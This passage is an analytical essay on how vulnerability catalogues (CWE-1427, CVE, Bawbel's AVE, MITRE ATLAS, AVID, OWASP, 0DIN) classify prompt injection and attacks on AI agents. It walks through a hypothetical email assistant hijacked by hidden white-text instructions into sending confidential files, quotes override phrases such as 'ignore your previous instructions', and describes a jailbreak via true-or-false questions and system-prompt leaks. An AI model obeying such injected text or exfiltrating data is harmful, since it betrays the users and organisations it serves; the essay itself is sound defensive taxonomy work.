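MITRE prefers CNAs to cite Base entries, which are specific enough to suggest methods of detection and prevention. CWE-1427 has a parent, CWE-77, but no variants, though MITRE could add some. A variant for tool descriptions might be useful, because an agent's builder often handles those in different code from emails and could protect one and forget the other. A variant for white text would make less sense, since the builder's mistake is the same whatever colour the attacker chooses. Variants could therefore cover some of what people call attack classes, but not the attacker's wording or means of concealment.

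In its AI view, published with CWE 4.20 in April 2026, MITRE acknowledges that common attacks on AI remain hard to tell apart from the weaknesses behind them, even after many discussions in CWE's AI Working Group.

### What CWE-1427 describes

CWE took about 20 months to publish an entry on prompt injection. Users Manjesh24 and JosephTLucas submitted material in March and August 2023, respectively. Max Rattray of the security firm Praetorian made the main submission in June 2024, and the AI Working Group then gave feedback over several meetings. MITRE's *CWE Community WGs & SIGs* describes the group's task as finding and filling gaps in CWE's coverage of AI.

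While the submission was under review, MITRE released CWE 4.15, which added a prompt injection example to the existing entry for command injection. MITRE then added CWE-1427 in version 4.16, released on 19 November 2024. It has since revised CWE-1427 four times, changing the entry's references, examples and relationships, but not its basic description. GCVE still lists the entry's status as "Incomplete".

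CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", covers products that build prompts from outside data so that the model can't tell "user-supplied inputs" from the developer's instructions. This fits a chatbot whose user types "ignore your previous instructions", but it fits the email assistant less neatly, because the office worker is the user and the hidden line comes from a stranger. The longer description does cover outside sources such as Wikipedia, with a warning that builders should treat them as potentially malicious.

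The entry's advice to CNAs, however, is to check that the fault lies in how the product neutralises input while generating a prompt. If the main concern is jailbreaking, or a third-party source that the product should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection", the root cause might be a different weakness. This is a large exception because most of the attacks that worry builders of agents are indirect. Two careful CNAs could therefore classify the email assistant differently.

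The advice doesn't name the other weaknesses. For indirect injection, one candidate is CWE-349, accepting untrusted data along with trusted data. VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a CNA, cited it alongside CWE-1427 for a flaw recorded in the discoverDocs function of DeepSeek-Reasonix. CWE-349 describes the email assistant's problem fairly well if the mistake is understood as giving a stranger's message the authority of the worker's request. Accepting the message can't be the mistake, since the assistant is supposed to read mail.

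Jailbreaks are harder to classify. The nearest entry may be CWE-1039, which concerns automated recognition of things like images and sounds. It covers products that don't properly handle inputs altered to make the system recognise the wrong concept. A filter that mistakes a disguised weapons request for a request for fiction has failed in roughly this way. But the entry would only loosely fit a model that recognises the request and answers it anyway.

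The title of CWE-1427 does not use "prompt injection", but the entry lists it as an alternate term. MITRE calls the phrase an "attack-oriented term" for modifying prompts, whether because of this weakness or others. By MITRE's account, CWE-1427 therefore covers one cause of prompt injection, and a CVE record can describe a prompt injection without citing CWE-1427.

### Text that a model has to read

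The name "improper neutralization" implies that a builder could have neutralised the input properly. Whether that is possible depends on how much the product can restrict what people type, as two examples in the January 2026 version of the entry show.

In one example, a program inserts two user-supplied CWE identifiers into a prompt that asks a model to explain the difference between the entries. An attacker adds a request for a pirate-style poem about parrots to the second identifier, and the model writes the poem. The suggested repair is to accept only "CWE-" followed by digits. This is neutralisation in the full sense, because a string of digits cannot contain an instruction and the repair doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

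The other example is a joke-telling agent with a secret token in its standing instructions. A user asks what it has been told about the secret, and the agent reveals the token. The entry suggests adding instructions that tell the model to refuse such requests. It claims that this significantly reduces the risk, but warns that only thorough testing and continuous monitoring could confirm that the dangerous behaviour has gone. It then suggests a better design, which is to keep the secret out of the instructions. That design works by removing what the attacker wanted, without neutralising anything.

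The email assistant is closer to the joke teller, because nobody can reduce ordinary correspondence to a fixed format. The entry nevertheless rates sanitising input as highly effective, and constructing prompts so that the model can distinguish between sources as moderately effective. But its longer description says that a model often cannot distinguish malicious language from the rest of a prompt. Both can be true only if sanitising means something like the digits-only rule. A supplier of free-text assistants could easily read the "High" rating as support for a filter, which the CVE Program's rules would treat as an inherently imperfect mitigation.

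CWE can include this weakness even though it has no complete fix. It already has an entry, CWE-242, for calling functions that can't be used safely. The standard example is gets() in C, which reads a line of input without checking whether it fits in the available memory. The programmer's mistake is to call the function at all. By analogy, the assistant's builder was wrong to let a model that reads strangers' mail send confidential files unsupervised. The analogy is limited because C programmers can switch to a safer function, while a builder who wants summaries of free text still needs a model.

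MITRE also argues that the mixing of instructions and data matters less to CWE than AI specialists think. Most CWE entries describe insecure behaviour, which may arise from a product's design, code or configuration, or from data, as in machine learning. Cisco, which had a seat on the AI Working Group's leadership committee through its subsidiary Robust Intelligence, gave the mixing more weight and wrote that it makes weaknesses in AI systems harder to identify and manage. MITRE's point is a good reason to have an entry for the cause, but Cisco's concern is more relevant to the advice inside the entry, because a developer who looks up CWE-1427 wants to know what to change.

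A name such as "reliance on a language model to separate instructions from data" would describe the mistake without implying that a fix exists. It would also point builders to decisions they control, such as which functions the model can call after reading untrusted text.

### The other AI entries

MITRE's AI view lists 17 weaknesses. Thirteen are general ones that often appear in AI products, such as path traversal and missing authorization. The other four are specific to AI:

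- CWE-1039 covers recognition systems that mishandle deceptive inputs. It is a Class, so it is broader than the others. It fits the misled image classifier that Lai and Spring compared with CWE-20 in 2023.
- CWE-1426 covers a product that uses a generative model and doesn't adequately check whether the output complies with its security, content or privacy policy.
- CWE-1427 covers prompt construction.
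- CWE-1434 covers inference parameters, the settings that control how a model produces its output, when they cause an unacceptably high rate of errors. A setting that makes the assistant's output more random, for example, might also change how often a hidden instruction succeeds.

CWE-1426 suits agents better than CWE-1427 in one respect. Under its description, nobody can directly control a generative model's behaviour, and the mistake is the product's failure to check the result. In the email case, the result is a call to the send function, with a recipient and some attachments. Ordinary code can compare the recipient's address with a list of permitted domains before sending anything.

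The theft could justify at least four entries, depending on which part of the design the CNA examines:

| What the builder did | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Put a stranger's text and the worker's request into one prompt without an effective distinction | CWE-1427 |
| Gave a tool for summarising mail the power to send it | CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges |
| Passed the model's output to the send function without checking it against company policy | CWE-1426 |
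| Never checked whether anyone had authorised the transfer | CWE-862, missing authorization |

CWE can express such combinations as chains, in which an attacker reaches one weakness after another, or as composites, in which all the weaknesses must be present at once. Two of the real vulnerabilities that CWE-1427 gives as examples are chains. In one, prompt injection made a framework fetch any address the attacker chose, which is server-side request forgery. In the other, it let the attacker run Python code through a library that writes database queries. The email theft is closer to a composite, because it depended on both the model and the application.

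A CVE record can also list several CWE entries. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) reports that CWE 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, added an "Overlaps" relationship for entries that cover some of the same ground, the option for MITRE to attach explanatory notes to relationships, and lifecycle phases specific to AI. CWE-1427 now lists training as a stage at which the weakness can arise, which implies that the model's developer may share responsibility with the application's builder.

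### Whether prompt injection is only a weakness

CWE-1427 gives some support to the view that prompt injection is a weakness and not a vulnerability. On this view, susceptibility to injected instructions is a general property of language models, so it belongs in CWE and no individual product should get a CVE number for it.

The general statement "Language models follow instructions in untrusted text" is right, and it describes a type of problem without identifying a product. But instances of that problem in specific products can still receive CVE numbers, just as a SQL injection flaw in a web shop's software can, even though SQL injection already has CWE-89.

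The argument can be made more carefully by accepting this and adding that every product containing a language model is then an instance. Customers would learn from a CVE record only that the product contains a model, which they probably knew. This would be persuasive if injection had the same effect everywhere, but according to CWE-1427 its consequences are "entirely contextual". They range from offensive language to running an attacker's code, if the product connects the model's output to something that executes code. An assistant that can't send mail still has the weakness, but an attacker can't use the hidden line to steal files by mail. How the general weakness becomes a particular vulnerability depends on the product's functions and limits, which differ between suppliers.

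It is therefore right to treat prompt injection purely as a weakness when a report shows only that a model followed an injected instruction, but not when the report also shows what the instruction achieved in a named product and which limit was missing.

### How CNAs use the entry

GCVE's list of vulnerabilities that cite CWE-1427 grew from 19 records in mid-October 2026 to 32 by early December. The list is still small, and it is a poor count of prompt injection flaws.

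The list includes records whose main fault is something else. The ten with the highest CVE numbers fall into five groups, judging by their descriptions:

| Where the fault lies | Products |
|---|---|
| Outside text enters an agent's instructions | Vikunja veans, DeepSeek-Reasonix |
| A chatbot reveals its standing instructions to a user | OpsTree REMS |
| A tool lacks a limit, or the model can switch the limit off | Vibe-Trading, LangAlpha, Strands Agents Tools |
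| Another part of the product has a conventional flaw | Lavish, Kiro Web |
| The product has no apparent connection with language models | IBM i, Johnson Controls EasyIO Neo |

Vikunja veans fits CWE-1427 best. It copied project titles word for word into the block of text that a coding agent treated as authoritative, so a project member could give the agent orders by renaming the project. Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha fit less well. Their records describe indirect injection, for which the CWE-1427 entry suggests considering another cause. The records attribute the flaws to tools that ran the model's commands without a list of permitted commands or an approval step, yet CWE-1427 is the only weakness either one cites. A developer who relied on it alone would learn to clean up prompts, but restricting the tools is the more dependable fix.

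The Johnson Controls record, CVE-2026-106020, appears to be a mistake. It describes an "LLM prompting" weakness that allows search order hijacking, in which an attacker puts a malicious copy of a component in the folder where a program will look first. The product is an installer for building-control software, and the record mentions no model or prompt apart from the name of the CWE entry. CWE-427, uncontrolled search path element, describes this weakness, and its number differs from CWE-1427 by one digit.

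A second record makes it more likely that CWE-1427 was chosen by mistake. On 3 December 2026, IBM published CVE-2026-124158, which affects its IBM i operating system and cites only CWE-1427. The flaw is an "unqualified library call", meaning that a program calls a component without specifying which library contains it, so the system has to search for it. This is again close to CWE-427, and nothing in the record concerns AI. Two unrelated suppliers are much more likely to have picked the same wrong entry from a list than to have both found prompt injection in a search path. Unless the CNAs correct them, both records will inflate any count of AI vulnerabilities based on CWE-1427.

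CNAs also apply CWE-1427 to jailbreaks. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, cited it for Millie, a customer-service chatbot whose users could get around its restrictions by phrasing requests as true-or-false questions. According to the record, the attacker evades limits that the model acquired in training. The entry's guidance suggests looking for another root cause in such a case, but INCIBE would have had trouble finding a better entry.

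The list omits many relevant flaws too. Only 19 records cited CWE-1427 in mid-October 2026, if the list was complete, so at least five of the 24 numbered IDEsaster vulnerabilities must cite other entries. The true number is probably much higher, because the 19 included flaws in GitLab and other products outside that collection. Those other entries may well be correct, since operating system command injection can be the more useful classification when an agent runs a command it should have blocked. But anyone searching by CWE-1427 would miss these flaws and their connection with prompt injection.

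### Counting AI vulnerabilities across the CVE list

Researchers can avoid relying on CWE labels by classifying the records themselves. Maugeri (2025) did this for about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, presented at the AISec workshop in October 2025. The classifier was an actor-critic system of several AI agents, in which one agent proposes an answer and another criticises it. It sorted the records into three categories: unrelated to AI, conventional flaws in the AI supply chain (the software that people use to build and run models), and "Adversarial AI". It then matched the adversarial records to NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

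About 1.57% of the records were relevant to AI. Supply-chain flaws made up 1.05% of the total (roughly 1,340 records) and adversarial flaws 0.52% (roughly 670). Two-thirds of the AI-related records therefore described the kind of flaw that CVE and CWE have always handled. Disclosures with adversarial implications became more common from 2024, but several of NIST's attack categories had few records.

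The adversarial count of 670 is sensitive to small classification errors. If the classifier had wrongly placed 0.25% of ordinary records in that category, it would have added about 320 false cases, almost half the reported total. The study's abstract includes no error rate, so the count is best treated as a rough estimate. It also isn't directly comparable with GCVE's list, because the adversarial category is broader than prompt injection and many of its records predate CWE-1427.

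A commercial count gives a similar overall share. TrendAI's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* identified 6,086 vulnerabilities affecting AI systems among 330,239 CVE records from 2018 to 2025, or about 1.8%. It counted 2,130 in 2025, up 34.6% on the previous year, while CVE records overall rose 17.9%. This growth may reflect more AI software with ordinary bugs, so it doesn't show how quickly behavioural attacks are increasing.

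Maugeri concludes that current disclosure practices capture adversarial threats poorly, and asks for more detailed CVE records and more research on the neglected categories. The study also recommends that future classifiers use full advisories and related CWE and CAPEC entries. Full advisories would probably help, but the CWE labels need more care, because a classifier that relied on them would have counted an IBM search-path flaw as prompt injection. A category may also have few records because researchers haven't looked for such attacks, or because CNAs decided that the attacks weren't vulnerabilities under CVE's rules.

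### The CWE-AGNT proposals

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has proposed more specific entries for agents. A March 2026 draft lists six, labelled "CWE-AGNT". Two of the proposed titles, "goal misalignment through instruction injection" and "excessive autonomy", show how hard it is to describe agents' failures as builders' mistakes.

"Goal misalignment" is the agent's state after a successful attack, when it pursues the attacker's aim instead of the user's, and "instruction injection" is how the attacker caused it. Neither part of the title identifies anything the builder did wrong. A reviewer can look for a missing authorization check in a design before anyone attacks it, but would have to attack the agent, or imagine doing so, to find goal misalignment. The title would fit better in an attack catalogue or a list of CWE-1427's possible consequences.

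MITRE also sometimes names a weakness after an attack, as it does with CWE-918, "Server-Side Request Forgery". The description of CWE-918 then identifies the mistake, which is that the server doesn't sufficiently ensure that a request goes to the expected destination. The Alliance could likewise keep its title if the description identified a mistake. CWE-1427 already covers most of the obvious candidate, which is the agent's failure to keep its assigned task separate from the text it reads. To justify a new entry, the Alliance would need to identify a different mistake, such as an agent's failure to compare its planned actions with the user's original request before carrying them out.

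"Excessive autonomy" is closer to a mistake, because a builder decides how much an agent may do alone. It also overlaps with existing entries, as MITRE's AI view gives "Excessive Agency" as another name for CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges. That term comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that it ranks third on OWASP's 2026 list for language model applications, after prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure.

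CWE-250 covers an agent that has more privileges than its task requires. If the email assistant only needs to summarise messages, its ability to send mail is an unnecessary privilege, and no new entry is needed. But if the assistant was bought to answer routine mail, it needs the send function, so CWE-250 does not apply. The builder's mistake in that case is letting the assistant send unusual or damaging messages without asking the office worker.

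CWE-862 (Missing Authorization) doesn't quite describe this either. The assistant acts for a worker who is entitled to send files, so a conventional check of her permissions would succeed, but nothing checks whether she wanted this particular file sent.

Cross-site request forgery is a similar problem in web security. A malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to a site where the visitor is logged in, and the site accepts it because it comes from a valid user's browser. CWE-352 describes the site's mistake as failing to verify that the user intended the request. CWE-441 covers the "confused deputy", a component that an attacker causes to use its own authority on the attacker's behalf. Both are close to what happened with the email, but MITRE's AI view includes neither. Adding them to the view, with examples involving agents, would cover much of what "excessive autonomy" seems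 to mean.

CWE still has some room for a new entry, because CWE-352 deals with web requests, while an agent may delete files, move money or change its own settings. A new Base entry would cover automated agents that take consequential actions without confirmation, a mistake that a reviewer could find and a developer could fix. It would fit the coding agents with access to production databases as well as the email assistant. Its title would also avoid the word "excessive", which doesn't specify how much autonomy is too much.

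The CWE-AGNT labels are not official CWE identifiers, which MITRE issues as plain numbers. MITRE added no new weaknesses in version 4.20, the first release after the Alliance's draft. Version 5.0 added 16 that October, but it is unclear whether any came from the draft. There was enough time for that, since Rattray's prompt injection submission appeared in CWE after five months. The Alliance could submit its proposals through the same public repository, where reviewers would have to decide what mistake each one describes.

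## Separate catalogues for attacks on agents

"Goal misalignment through instruction injection" is a poor name for a builder's mistake, but it would be an ordinary title in one of the several existing catalogues of attacks. The security company Bawbel launched one of the newest, Agentic Vulnerability Enumeration (AVE), in 2026. AVE gives attacks on agents identifiers that look almost exactly like CVE numbers. The project's front page, Bawbel's *AVE*, describes it as the "same idea as CVE and CWE, applied to agents". Many of AVE's difficulties come from combining CVE and CWE, which are two different ideas.

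### The case for a separate catalogue

Chak writes in *Why we built AVE* that when Bawbel began scanning agents' files in late 2025, it found that researchers had no common names for attacks. Some used "tool poisoning" and others "tool description injection" for hiding instructions in the text that describes a tool to a model. Bawbel also found that CVE records contained nothing a scanner could search for in a skill file that nobody had run yet.

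The IDEsaster records and the CWE-1427 list support Chak's complaint, since neither shows which flaws share a method. A tester who wants to try a known method on a new agent therefore has no obvious place in CVE or CWE to look it up.

An entry for an attack class also needs no product version. It can describe hidden instructions in email without listing the assistants that follow them, and it stays useful after any one supplier fixes its product. It can cover the malicious skill file, which CVE's rule on malicious code would normally exclude. A company that finds such a file on a developer's laptop still needs a name for it, if only to warn others.

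The most practical argument for a separate catalogue is that its entries could describe how to detect an attack. The entry for the email assistant could give mail administrators two checks. One looks for text in the same colour as its background. The other raises an alert whenever the assistant reads a stranger's message, opens several confidential files and then writes to a new outside address. The first check fails once the attacker stops hiding text this way, but the second would still work however the message was reworded, because it looks for what the agent does. CVE's required fields have no place for either check, although a CNA could put them in a linked advisory.

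All this is a good case for a catalogue of attack methods, but shared names help only if different people who see the same attack would choose the same entry.

### How AVE works

An AVE identifier consists of the letters AVE, a year and a five-digit number, as in AVE-2026-00001. According to Bawbel's *AVE Specification*, nobody may reuse or delete a published identifier, and Bawbel marks a record as disputed if it turns out to be wrong. Each record is supposed to cover one attack class and all its variants.

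The specification lists 28 fields and requires 27 of them, all except a web address for the researcher. The most useful ones concern detection:

- a "behavioral fingerprint", which describes the attack's characteristic behaviour in one sentence
- tags for the capabilities that the attack uses
- the number of documented variants
- step-by-step instructions for finding the attack
- at least two indicators of compromise, which are traces that suggest an attack has taken place

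A record must also name at least one affected platform, such as the coding agent Cursor, and the registries where people download the affected components, although "any" is acceptable. It has no field for affected or fixed versions. Other fields give remediation advice, a severity score and the matching codes in several other catalogues.

The project's front page gives a shorter list of 16 required fields. It leaves out the affected platforms and registries, so a contributor who relied on it could submit a record that doesn't meet the specification.

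To propose a record, a contributor needs a real occurrence or a working proof of concept. The attack class must be new to AVE and specific to agents' components. The contributor must supply at least one pattern for Bawbel's scanner, which checks files for known attacks. Bawbel aims to acknowledge a submission within 48 hours and publish it within 14 days, and it offers a $10 bounty for each accepted record.

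The catalogue is small and grew quickly at first. The repository's page, *Agentic Vulnerability Enumeration (AVE) Records*, listed 45 records in mid-May 2026, and the catalogue had 48 by June. The page lists two tools as working with AVE, Bawbel's own scanner and its threat database, PiranhaDB. Bawbel also owns the numbering system and decides which records to accept.

AVE differs from CVE in that it can describe an attack without naming a vulnerable product. Bawbel's comparison overstates how different the two are. CVE doesn't require exact reproduction, a specific software version or a supplier's patch, although Bawbel states that it requires all three. CVE also doesn't assign a separate record to each wording of an attack, although Bawbel contrasts "one CVE per instance" with a single AVE record for all variants.

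### Filing the email theft

The email assistant is a fair test of AVE's classes, because hidden instructions in a message are among the best-known attacks on agents. Four of the 48 records look like candidates, judging by their titles:

| Record | Title | What the title describes | Whether the theft fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00007 | Goal Hijacking via Prompt Injection | An effect and a method | Yes, but so would most successful injections |
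| 00016 | Indirect Prompt Injection via RAG Retrieval | A method and a channel | Only if the assistant found the message by searching |
| 00028 | File Content Injection | A channel | Only if an email counts as a file |
| 00013 | PII Exfiltration Pattern | An effect | Only if the stolen files held personal data |

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the model's prompt. EchoLeak worked roughly this way, whereas the office worker's assistant read the morning's messages in order. Two nearly identical thefts could therefore belong under different numbers because of how each product found the messages.

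Record 00007 is the safest choice, but it is too broad to be informative. The security firm Adversa AI calls prompt injection a technique and goal hijack an outcome. The title of 00007 joins the two, so it could cover an agent that misbehaves for any attacker through any channel. A fifth record, 00010, "Hidden Instruction Concealment", fits the white text but none of what followed.

An analyst could cite all the records that apply. Several CWE entries fitted the same theft, which caused little trouble because each described a different thing the builder had done. The overlap between AVE's candidates is less helpful. One describes how the text arrived and another what the attacker gained, so they aren't alternatives, and the format has no field for relating them. The overlap also affects AVE's admission test, in which a contributor is supposed to show that no existing record covers an attack.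 It is hard to think of an injection that 00007 doesn't already cover.

Some titles describe developers' mistakes rather than attacks. Record 00047 covers hardcoded credentials, and 00033 covers unsafe deserialization (turning stored data back into program objects without checking it). CWE has listed both for years as CWE-798 and CWE-502. Record 00038, "Unbounded Tool Use", is close to CWE-250 and to the permission combinations that Salomon and colleagues want companies to record internally.

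The first release of Bawbel's scanner, *v0.1.0*, lists 00002 as "MCP tool description prompt injection" and 00003 as "Environment variable exfiltration", but their names are now "Tool Poisoning via Description Manipulation" and "Data Exfiltration via Credential Theft". The first change is harmless because both titles describe the same trick. The second matters more because environment variables (settings that a computer passes to its programs) are only one place where a thief might find credentials. Anyone who cited 00003 in an early report now appears to have meant something broader. Such changes are forgivable in a catalogue a few months old, but they limit the usefulness of permanent numbers.

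A clean scan is also little evidence that an agent resists the attack class. In a sample run shown in Bawbel's *Agentic AI component security scanner*, a line in a skill file that begins "Ignore all previous" triggers record 00007. Checking for such lines before installing a skill is sensible, but the office worker's assistant could have clean files and still obey a polite request that arrives later by email. The record may cover every variant of the attack, while its scanner rule covers only some wordings in scanned files.

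### Poisoned models and malicious skills

The specification's scope includes fine-tuned models, with poisoning and backdoor triggers as the main attacks on them. But it excludes flaws in "agent runtime software such as model weights" and assigns those to CVE. A backdoor in a fine-tuned model is stored in its weights, so the weights appear to be both in and out of scope.

Perhaps Bawbel meant to include models that someone has tampered with and exclude accidental flaws in the software that runs them. That boundary would be workable, but AVE would then, oddly, cover the models that fit CVE best, since poisoned models are the one exception that even NVIDIA allows. The question has had no practical effect so far, because none of the 48 titles mentions a poisoned model and the front page's template doesn't list models as a component type.

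Skill files matter more, because they are central to what Bawbel does. Chak, for example, calls a skill file that tells an agent to steal credentials "an AVE". If the author wrote that instruction on purpose, the file is malware, like the expense-report skill. A catalogue may include malware, and defenders would benefit from a good one. But calling malware a vulnerability causes trouble when somebody has to decide what to do next. The owner of a vulnerable product should repair it, whereas the owner of a malicious file should delete it and find out what it has already taken.

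AVE's disclosure rules don't distinguish mistakes from deliberate attacks. Bawbel gives a component's publisher 90 days' notice before publishing a record, or 14 days if the severity is critical. This is normal courtesy to a supplier that has made a mistake, but if the publisher is the attacker, it gives them a warning. Bawbel notifies the registry at the same time, and the registry could remove the file at once, so the rule may do little harm in practice. A separate procedure for deliberate attacks would still be better.

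The specification's example of how AVE complements CVE has a similar gap. If a skill file contains both a conventional flaw in its Python code and a prompt injection, Bawbel would give the flaw a CVE number and the injection an AVE number. The example leaves out the agent that loaded the file, which may have its own flaw that needs a CVE number.

### The same theft in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE began ATLAS in 2020 as a catalogue of how attackers target AI systems. It groups attackers' techniques under tactics, which are the goals the techniques serve, such as stealing data. EC-Council, a training organisation, counts 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations.

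ATLAS had at least made substantial progress towards a systematic enumeration of attacks on agents when an earlier post by Bawbel claimed that nobody else had published one. The autumn 2025 release notes in MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) include new techniques for stealing data through an agent's tools and harvesting credentials from its configuration.

The email theft uses several techniques in ATLAS too, but they fall into a sequence. The descriptions in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) fit the case closely:

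| What happened | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|
| The stranger wrote the instruction in white text on white | AML.T0068, LLM Prompt Obfuscation |
| The text entered the company by email | AML.T0093, Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application |
| The model obeyed it | AML.T0051.001, LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
| The assistant searched for confidential files | AML.T0085.001, Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools |
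| The assistant sent them outside | AML.T0086, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |

The entry for T0068 mentions text in the same colour as its background, and the one for T0086 lists sending emails as a variant. Two analysts might still disagree about a step but would be describing the same theft. If a second attacker hid instructions in a shared document and used the same send function, most of the sequence would stay the same, and the difference would be easy to see.

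The boundaries between entries aren't always clear. T0099, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, covers hostile content in a source that an agent's tool can read, which could easily describe an inbox. MITRE explains how the entry relates to its neighbours. Content that comes in through a public-facing application "may also" be T0093, content on an attacker's website may be T0078, and a tool that deliberately falsifies its own output comes under T0110. This allows some double counting, but an analyst can see where it will happen.

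MITRE also treats malicious skills more carefully than Bawbel does. T0110, AI Agent Tool Poisoning, covers skills whose behaviour differs from what they claim to do. The expense-report skill qualifies because the agent reads its instruction to upload passwords as part of the job. A skill package that only carries ordinary malware may not qualify, and MITRE suggests describing it as a malicious package instead. ATLAS catalogues what attackers do, so it can include the expense-report skill without calling it a vulnerability.

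Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit 16 organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase, with helping to add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) ran the project. ATLAS now has monthly releases and a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones. Growing this fast has caused problems. In the July 2026 data, a reference to stealing session cookies points to T0103, which covers deploying an AI agent, instead of T0113. MITRE also renames techniques. For example, "LLM Plugin Compromise" became "AI Agent Tool Invocation".

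### AVID, OWASP and 0DIN

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the US non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, started with two kinds of entry. A "vulnerability" described a problem, and one or more "reports" gave concrete examples of it. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, counted 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and only 10 reports. AVID's original scope extended well beyond security. One report, for example, was about a language model that judged a neutral sentence about a film differently depending on which country the sentence mentioned.

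Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* later announced 277 new reports and a narrower focus on general-purpose AI, including agents. Many of the reports are existing CVE records, and others come from automated attacks on models. AVID has stopped adding vulnerabilities for now because the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. This seems a sensible response to the problem AVE has run into, because a report such as AVID-2026-R0018, on prompt injection in GPT Academic, remains useful evidence however anyone later defines the class. Users can sort the reports by ATLAS technique, AVID's own categories or a scheme of their own.

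OWASP's lists of the ten most important risks use much broader categories. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduced by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario in December 2025, numbers its risks from ASI01 to ASI10. EchoLeak is the example for ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, while ASI10, Rogue Agents, doesn't require an attacker. These categories suit a training course or a design review, but they are too few to distinguish one attack from another. The codes in OWASP's list for language model applications are also less useful as identifiers because they change with the ranking. Excessive Agency was sixth in the 2025 edition and third in 2026. Krawczyk and colleagues similarly find another OWASP guide to AI security useful as an overview but don't consider it a vulnerability database.

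0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, publicly discloses individual jailbreaks and similar attacks, along with the models on which they worked. This is close to the count by model in the example of the ten assistants, and it suits jailbreaks, which CVE mostly excludes. It suits the email theft less well, because a disclosure about a model can't show whether a particular assistant was able to send the files. AVID's new reports include results from 0DIN's jailbreak scans.

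Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing language models, has a database with similar entries drawn from research papers. Its entry *Agent Goal Reframing Exploit* (2026) covers one way of rewording an agent's task and names seven models on which researchers tried it. *Prompt Injection Alignment Bypass* covers indirect prompt injection in general, through websites, code and email, and names no models. Like AVE, the database therefore has entries that vary widely in scope. Promptfoo avoids one source of confusion by stating on each entry that its number is not a CVE identifier.

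| Catalogue | What one entry names | Who issues it | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVE | An attack method, a channel, an effect or a builder's mistake | Bawbel | 48 records by June 2026 |
| AVID reports | One failure, usually in a named product or model | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance | 277 added in the rebuild; a release planned every one or two weeks |
| AVID vulnerabilities | A problem that may have several reports | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance | No new entries for now |
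| ATLAS techniques | One step in an attack | MITRE | Monthly releases |
| OWASP lists | A broad category of risk | OWASP's volunteers | New editions from time to time |
| 0DIN disclosures | One attack and the models it worked on | Mozilla | Scan results included in AVID's rebuild |
| Promptfoo's database | One research finding, narrow or broad | Promptfoo | Entries added in 2026 |

None of the other catalogues issues identifiers for the same thing as CVE. AVID's reports come closest, but AVID often takes them from CVE.

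### What AVE adds to ATLAS

AVE's main contribution is its detection material. An ATLAS technique has a description, the kinds of AI system it applies to and a maturity rating, but no list of traces to look for. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive measures, doesn't yet fill this gap for indirect prompt injection, the technique most relevant to the email assistant. Its page on the technique, *Indirect*, has no artifacts (the files, messages and other digital objects that an attack touches), only a request for readers to contribute some. A security team searching a thousand skill files would find AVE more useful.

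AVE also has narrower entries for some attacks on MCP. Record 00041, for instance, covers malicious text in a server card, the file in which an MCP server describes itself. ATLAS would probably group this with many other attacks under poisoned tool definitions. The narrower entry is more useful to someone writing a scanner rule, because it identifies the file to check.

These strengths would suit a set of detection notes organised under ATLAS techniques. The specification already requires each record to list the matching techniques, so Bawbel wouldn't have to change much, but it would have to match them more carefully. The specification's sample record 00001 cites T0054, the ATLAS technique for jailbreaks, but the published record 00001 is about an agent fetching instructions from outside. The sample may be only a template. The scanner's sample output has a clearer mistake. It labels OWASP's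 ASI08 "Goal Hijacking", but ASI08 is Cascading Failures and goal hijacking is ASI01.

AVE adds little as a naming scheme and may make the confusion over names worse. Chak wanted to stop the same attack from having several names, but tool poisoning now has one number in AVE and another in ATLAS, and researchers have to know that both refer to the same attack.

### Whether attack catalogues compete with CVE

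EchoLeak's CVE record identifies the affected product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, while OWASP uses the incident as its example of goal hijacking. The two entries do not conflict, and an ATLAS description could add the steps of the attack. A customer who wants to know whether Microsoft has dealt with the flaw needs the CVE record, while someone designing a different assistant would learn more from the OWASP entry and an ATLAS description. Chak accepts this division and writes that AVE's goal "is not to replace CVE".

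Chak is wrong, though, to assign flaws in code to CVE and behavioural attacks to AVE, because CVE already has records for behavioural attacks on GitLab, Copilot and Vikunja veans. The better division is between a flaw in a particular product and a method that works on many products, whether or not the method relies on a model's behaviour.

The two systems could still compete for researchers' reports. Bawbel's *Security Policy* invites anyone who finds a real vulnerability in an MCP server to treat it as a candidate for a new AVE record. If Mohiuddin had reported the flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox only to Bawbel, Bawbel would have told Google and might have published a record about servers that fetch any address an agent supplies. Google's customers would have had no CVE record listing the affected versions. The later report about JPMorgan's server might not have produced a record, since AVE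 would already have covered that class of flaw.

AVE's format makes it hard to track individual products even when Bawbel knows about them. A record has one status for the whole class, such as "active" or "mitigated", so neither word would be accurate if four of the ten assistants received a fix. Another required field records whether anyone is coordinating a "kill switch", which makes sense for one malicious file on a registry but not for a method that anyone can use. The CERT Coordination Center's notes are better for tracking products because they list each supplier's response separately.

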